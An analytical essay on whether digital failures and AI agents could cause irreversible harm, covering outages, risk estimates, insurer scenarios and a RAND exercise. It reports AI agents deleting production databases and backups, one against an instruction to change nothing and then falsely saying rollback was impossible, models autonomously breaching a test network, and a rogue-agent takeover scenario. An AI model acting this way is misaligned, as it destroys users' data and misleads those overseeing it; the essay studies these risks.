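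A device that nobody can reach or reprogram has to be replaced, even if its hardware still works. In February 2022, an attack on the satellite company Viasat overwrote the software in tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which went on generating power. The modems were physically undamaged, but many customers couldn't easily restore them, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

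When equipment has to be replaced, recovery depends on how fast factories can supply it. Suppose a country needs 300 large transformers and the world's factories can supply it with 60 a year. The country would wait a year or more for the first delivery, and the deliveries would then take five years. Iran, by contrast, replaced its centrifuges within months because it made them itself and had spares.

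Engineers can sometimes repair damaged equipment instead of replacing it. In 2013, gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a California substation, and Denkenberger and colleagues report that repairs and improvements took about a month. Losing ten transformers would be expensive, but a large grid can usually route power around them. Several hundred might be more than the whole industry could replace during the reserve time. No software attack is known to have destroyed even ten. Many machines also have protective devices that work without the control software, which makes it harder to destroy many of them unless the attacker can disable those devices too.

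### Could humanity fail to recover its industry?

Denkenberger and colleagues consider what would happen if electricity, and with it most industry, stopped worldwide. They think this is unlikely to cause human extinction directly, but fear that cities and cooperation beyond the clan could break down. Recovery might then fail because the easily reached coal, oil and ores are gone, the climate has become less stable, or survivors have permanently lost technical knowledge. A long decline would also leave humanity exposed to a supervolcano or an asteroid. Even if industry returned, the trauma might have made totalitarian government more likely.

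They wanted to compare spending on preparation for such a loss with spending on AI safety, so they needed numbers. They ran two versions of the same model with different inputs.

| Average input | Mainly Denkenberger and a conference poll | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a near-total global loss of industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Resulting loss of humanity's long-term potential | 16% | 7% |

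A 16 per cent loss of potential counts the same as a 16 per cent chance of losing the whole future. Multiplying each column gives an expected loss of about 0.05 per cent a year in the first version and 0.006 per cent in the second, nearly an eightfold difference.

Nearly all of this is judgement. The 16 per cent comes from the audience at a 2018 conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them knew about existential risk, and they had just heard a talk on it. They chose from broad ranges, and half chose "10% to 100%", which the researchers recorded as 30 per cent. Those answers account for 15 of the 16 percentage points. The overall average would have been about 7 per cent, the same as Sandberg's figure, if those people had meant 12 per cent, and about 31 per cent if they had meant 60.

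The yearly chances rest on slightly more evidence, since scientists have estimated how often extreme solar storms occur, but those estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Later work has also weakened this part of the case. ALLFED's 2024 summary describes a study, co-authored by Denkenberger, of how many transformers a severe solar storm would overheat. The study found that up to 1 per cent of people in Europe and North America might lose power for a long time, and that a global catastrophe was very unlikely.

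The model rests on even less evidence when the cause is digital. Denkenberger and colleagues list a coordinated cyberattack among the possible triggers but know of no quantitative estimate of its probability, so we can't tell from the 0.3 and 0.09 per cent figures how much of the risk comes from software. A purely digital failure is also the trigger least suited to their argument, which depends on industry staying down for years. The power stations, transformers and trained engineers would still be there, and there would be a few months of stored food while the engineers restarted the grid. To keep industry down longer, the failure would have to destroy equipment, scatter the people who run it, or recur faster than they could repair the damage.

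## How far the past record applies to a world of AI agents

No digital failure has yet done irreversible harm on a civilizational scale, such as keeping a country's industry down for years. Sceptics reasonably cite this as evidence for their view, but the record is short, and nearly all of it comes from a time when people wrote, ran and repaired software themselves. AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision, now do a growing share of that work.

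### What 25 recoveries can show

Take 25 large failures, about as many as Johansmeyer's dataset contains, none of which did irreversible harm on that scale. Let p be the chance that a large failure does. If p is the same for every failure and the failures are independent, the chance of 25 recoveries in a row is (1 − p)<sup>25</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

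(1 − p)<sup>25</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/25</sup> ≈ 0.113

So the record gives good grounds for rejecting only chances of permanent failure above about 11 per cent. It is too short to distinguish a chance of 1 per cent, which would produce 25 recoveries in a row 78 per cent of the time, from one of 0.1 per cent. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take about 300 failures, none of them permanent, or three centuries at the past rate of roughly one a year.

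The 11 per cent figure is an upper limit on the chance that a large failure is irreversible, not an estimate of that chance. If the true chance were 11 per cent, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that at least one of the next ten large failures would be irreversible, which hardly anybody believes.

Counting 10,000 failures would lower the bound to 0.03 per cent, but most of them would be events like crashed web shops, whose recovery is weak evidence that a continent without payments would recover. Many of the 25 failures were also similar: they were worms that spread through the same few Microsoft products. If the 25 provide only as much information as eight independent failures, the bound rises to 31 per cent.

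In a simple count, a narrow escape also looks the same as a clean recovery. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, give an example from nuclear power. The 2011 tsunami in Japan hit two nuclear stations at Fukushima. Daini happened to keep one external power line and avoided a complete blackout, while Daiichi lost its power and melted down. They ask whether Daini was better or just lucky. Nuclear engineers try to answer such questions by estimating how likely each near miss was to become an accident.

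Indonesia's locked data centre was a near miss, because much of its recovery depended on criminals giving away the key, whereas CrowdStrike's failure was never close to permanent. Suppose three of 25 failures had each had a one-in-five chance of ending in permanent loss, and the other 22 had none. The expected number of permanent losses would be 0.6, or 2.4 per cent per failure, even though none of the 25 caused one.

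Sceptics can justify a figure far below 11 per cent because they know a good deal about why systems recover. Suppose an analyst has studied offline copies, intact power stations and unaffected neighbours, and puts the chance of permanent harm at 1 per cent. She gives this judgement as much weight as a record of 100 failures, one of them permanent. Adding the 25 recoveries lowers her estimate to 1/125, or 0.8 per cent. Her optimism comes almost entirely from understanding the mechanisms of recovery rather than from the record. If AI changes those mechanisms, she should revise her estimate even if every failure so far has ended in recovery.

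### When the next event dwarfs the rest

A single digital event can make up much of the total damage. Wheatley and colleagues studied 1,713 American data breaches between 2005 and 2017, each of which exposed more than 10,000 items of personal information. One breach accounted for 3 billion of the 14 billion items exposed.

They describe the sizes of breaches with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a breach larger than u is also larger than x is

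Pr(X > x) = (x/u)<sup>−α</sup>

A smaller α means a heavier tail, so a few huge events account for more of the total. For breaches by outside hackers, α fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. At 0.35, about 45 per cent of the breaches above any given size are more than ten times that size, since 10<sup>−0.35</sup> is 0.45. If α were 3, only one in a thousand would be that large.

If the underlying process doesn't change, the next event has a 1 in 26 chance of being larger than all of the previous 25, however heavy the tail. But with an α of 0.35, an event that does exceed them all has a 45 per cent chance of being more than ten times as large as the previous largest. The formula somewhat overstates this chance, because thieves can't steal more data records than exist, and the very largest breaches were smaller than it predicts.

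In spring 2018, Wheatley and colleagues forecast how many items hackers would take from American organisations in the second half of that year. Their median forecast was 0.5 billion, with a 5 per cent chance of more than 7 billion, which would have roughly doubled the total since 2005. They write that the outcome was close to the median, but they also put it at 4.5 billion, nine times the median, so one of the two statements must be wrong.

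All of this concerns severity, since a breach copies data without destroying it. But the number of items breached overstates how much more severe the biggest breaches are. Wheatley and colleagues collected cost estimates of about $150 an item for moderate breaches but only $1 to $5 for the largest. At $150 an item, a breach of 10,000 items costs $1.5 million. At $2 an item, a breach of 100 million items costs $200 million, which is about 130 times as much for 10,000 times as many items.

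Heavy tails still matter to whether harm is permanent, because permanent harm often begins when a failure lasts longer than people's reserves. A country whose longest payment outage lasted a day has very little evidence about what a ten-week outage would do.

### What insurers expect and imagine

Insurers have to price failures larger than any they have seen, so they ask experts. In 2025 the reinsurer Munich Re and CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, surveyed 93 security specialists, many of them from American organisations and large companies. ASIS's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests* reports that the specialists would be surprised if malicious software infected 10 per cent of the world's computers, and that they considered infection of a quarter shocking but possible. They expected that such software could infect 5 per cent within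 a week, and did not rule out 12 hours. By comparison, CrowdStrike's faulty update reached less than 1 per cent of Windows computers.

They thought a company could lose 1 per cent of its annual revenue if its most important cloud provider went down for a day. Half of them expected a five-day outage to cost at least seven times as much as a one-day one. On that estimate, losses would grow faster than the length of the outage, as one would expect if customers were running out of stocks and cash.

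Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, published a scenario in 2023 in which an attack on a major payments system cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That figure is the average of three versions, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. It is less than 1 per cent of what the world produces in five years, a smaller share of output than is lost in many ordinary recessions.

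The survey reports judgements and Lloyd's describes a scenario, so neither is a measurement. Both come from businesses that sell cyber insurance or risk models and gain if customers worry, although an insurer that exaggerates the risk too much will lose business to a cheaper one. Both cover how far a failure spreads and what it costs. The survey comes closest to addressing permanence when it reports that the specialists rated up-to-date backups among the best protections, but backups help only if they survive the failure.

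### One model behind many systems

Two banks that buy software from different suppliers usually have different bugs. If both suppliers use the same AI model to write and check their code, the banks may share some bugs without knowing it. Hacker and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure, which comes from one widely used model, from a failure in which several models fail together because they learned from similar data or have similar designs. In the second case, switching to another company's model might give little protection, because that model could fail for the same reason.

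A shared model could also make recovery harder. Suppose a bank uses AI agents built on the same model to write its payment software, watch for faults and restore the system after a crash. One flaw in the model could cause a fault, keep the monitoring agents from detecting it and spoil the restoration. The bank can protect itself by keeping a few engineers who can do this work without the model and by testing restored data with older, simpler programs, though both precautions cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

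This argument is mostly about how far an error could spread. A flaw that reaches a thousand companies might still be as easy to fix as CrowdStrike's.

### When an agent deletes the data

Several AI agents have already deleted live databases, sometimes with the backups. On 26 February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to update a website. The agent deleted the platform of his online school, DataTalks.Club, including two and a half years of students' homework and projects, along with the automatic snapshots. Grigorev describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. According to Fortune (2026), a small setup mistake on a new laptop had left the automation unable to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. Grigorev paid AWS for faster support, and it helped him restore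 the database in about 24 hours.

Two months later, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database and the attached backups in nine seconds. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the Cursor agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, misused a powerful access key during a routine task. The cloud provider, Railway, let a single command delete the backups as well, and PocketOS was down for 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The data at first seemed unrecoverable, but Railway restored it, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware, and widened its policy of holding deleted data for 48 hours.

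In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a programming company, deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that the database could not be rolled back, but he tried anyway and the rollback worked. A user who believed the agent's claim might have given up on recoverable data.

All three owners got their data back, which fits the sceptics' claim that a copy usually survives somewhere. In the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, the hosting company had apparently kept data the agent could not reach. But three recoveries out of three prove little, since the formula that gave an upper limit of 11 per cent for 25 failures gives 63 per cent for three. The sample is probably skewed as well, because PocketOS was in the news when Railway found its data, and a customer without that publicity might have got less help.

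Holding deleted data for 48 hours is a cheap safeguard against deletions, but it does nothing about integrity failures that people discover months later.

People make such mistakes too, as staff at Nottingham did when they overwrote the maternity records. Agents may make more in total simply because they do more work. If one task in a million ended in a destructive mistake and companies gave agents 100 million tasks a day, the agents would make 100 such mistakes every day.

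In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects "normal AI accidents" of this sort to become a permanent part of life. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems with little slack, because small faults combine in ways nobody foresees. Jackson also cites a survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five said they had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents.

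He is concerned that the costs of accidents could cancel out the benefits of AI, not that the damage would last. Frequent small accidents might even interrupt the drift towards fragility that Manheim describes, since a company whose agent has deleted one database will probably restrict access to its backups. But that lesson may not help against a flaw in a shared model, which could stay hidden until it affected everyone.

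### Errors that pass between agents

Unlike a deletion, a wrong entry can spread from one database to others. Suppose one agent records a wrong price, and each wrong entry leads another agent to make one new wrong entry every hour. The number of errors would double hourly, reaching 8 after three hours and nearly 17 million after a day. Restoring the first database would then be a small part of the work, because other companies' agents would already have placed orders and made payments based on its contents.

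Detection time matters far more than the size of the first mistake. If a monitoring agent raised the alarm after three hours, a clerk would have eight entries to correct. Tracing the errors also requires a log of which entry led to which, and many companies' logs don't cover what happens outside their own systems.

Research on chains of AI agents is still new. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In one of its demonstrations, a series of language models rewrote news articles, each working from the previous model's version. The articles became steadily less accurate, even though nobody had attacked the system and each model was doing what it had been asked to do.

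*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) concentrates on harm to society as a whole and examines two imagined cases, an electricity grid and a welfare system. In the grid case, agents that trade electricity might all react in the same way and make prices swing violently, or they might keep prices high without agreeing to do so. The paper also distinguishes sudden harm, such as a blackout, from slow erosion, which is closer to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Imagined cases can show that a failure is conceivable, but not how often it would occur or whether anyone could undo it.

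Stock markets have some experience with automated trading failures, although the programs involved were much simpler than AI agents. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. The authorities let most of those trades stand, and Knight lost more than $440 million. It needed a rescue within days and merged with a rival the following year.

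The market itself recovered both times. In 2010, somebody had the authority to reverse transactions, and a central record showed who had traded with whom. There may be no such authority or record when AI agents deal with one another across thousands of companies and dozens of countries.

### Break-ins for $168

Breaking into a well-defended network and finding its backups used to take skilled people a long time. The best evidence that this is changing is *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with good defences and no deliberately planted way in, and had three OpenAI models try to break into it without human help.

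| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier test networks.

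The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours and disconnect it. But an attacker who could get the same results would pay only $168,000 for a thousand attempts, and would not need most of them to succeed.

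*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that a shortage of human experts is the main reason cyber operations have not had strategic effects, and that AI eases that shortage. This weakens Lewis's argument that most groups lack the skill to cause a cyber catastrophe.

Lewis's points about retaliation and profit look stronger. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but not to change their goals much. Most criminals will still want a victim who can pay. The danger comes from the few who want destruction for its own sake and until now could not achieve it.

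So far nobody has seen the expected wave of attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that attacks had not risen in line with the record number of software patches. That summer, models from four leading AI companies reached real outside systems during security tests, but mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

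These tests and warnings concern how easily someone can break in, which affects how likely and how severe attacks are. They do not show how much an intruder could permanently destroy, since offline copies would still be out of reach.

### How much faster AI could make repairs

Claims that AI speeds up repairs are easier to find than measurements. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that AI was helping people to find and fix flaws faster than ever. His example was the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The kernel's developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The number of patches suggests that some future failures won't happen, but it doesn't measure how long repairs take after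 those that do.

A competition held by DARPA, the American military's research agency, comes closer. In the final in August 2025, automated systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, taking about 45 minutes per patch on average. No comparable measurement seems to exist for AI-led recovery from a large outage.

Writing the fix is often a small part of recovery. If diagnosis and programming take up a fraction f of the repair time and AI makes them s times faster, the new repair time, as a share of the old one, is

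(1 − f) + f/s

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but its customers needed about ten days to get 99 per cent of their machines working, so diagnosis took up roughly 0.5 per cent of the outage. Even an instant diagnosis would have saved them almost no time. At AWS, diagnosis took up about 20 per cent, and doing it ten times faster would have cut the outage from 15 hours to just over 12. The gain is larger when investigation takes up more of the outage. If it took up half of Jaguar Land Rover's five weeks without production, the same speed-up would have restarted the factories in under three weeks, which could have kept a supplier with a month's cash in business.

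Simpler engineering sometimes helps more. ASIS notes that CrowdStrike has since updated its software to automatically put a computer that keeps crashing into safe mode. This shortens the part of the repair that took ten days.

AI could help most with integrity failures. A clerk who needs ten minutes to check an entry would take about a century to find 1,000 unmarked errors in a register of a million entries. If 1,000 agents could each check an entry against outside evidence in ten seconds, they would finish in under three hours. But if they wrongly rejected one correct entry in a thousand, they would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. If they then "corrected" every flagged entry, the register would contain as many errors as before. The clerk could instead check the roughly 2,000 flagged entries herself in about two months.

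Cutting the time from a century to two months changes which losses count as irreversible. The improvement depends on some outside evidence surviving in a form the agents can read, and on the agents not sharing the flaw that caused the errors.

### What officials wanted to do about rogue agents

Any large recovery also depends on what governments decide in the first days. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times in 2025 to see how people would handle a crisis caused by AI agents. The 50 players acted as the president's most senior security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

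The players first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. People died at the start, so this was not a purely digital failure.

The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they thought the United States should prepare for war, perhaps over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not do both, and they had no reliable way to tell which was true. A mistake at that point could turn a repairable failure into a war, causing damage that backups could not undo.

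In the second half, players in all four runs worried that finance, food and health systems might be too badly compromised to be "easily recovered", and they wanted backup systems ready beforehand. The exercise otherwise hardly covers whether the damage would be permanent. Its scenario ends after about a week, before anyone would have found out what could be restored.

Some players also pointed out that the agents might control the telephone and data networks that a joint response would rely on. For that situation, CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* suggests setting up a physical operations centre where officials can meet in person. It adds that the American agency meant to coordinate the response has no clear power to give orders to other agencies.

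The players' ideas for fighting the agents ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Such weapons might stop the agents but could also destroy the equipment needed for a quick recovery.
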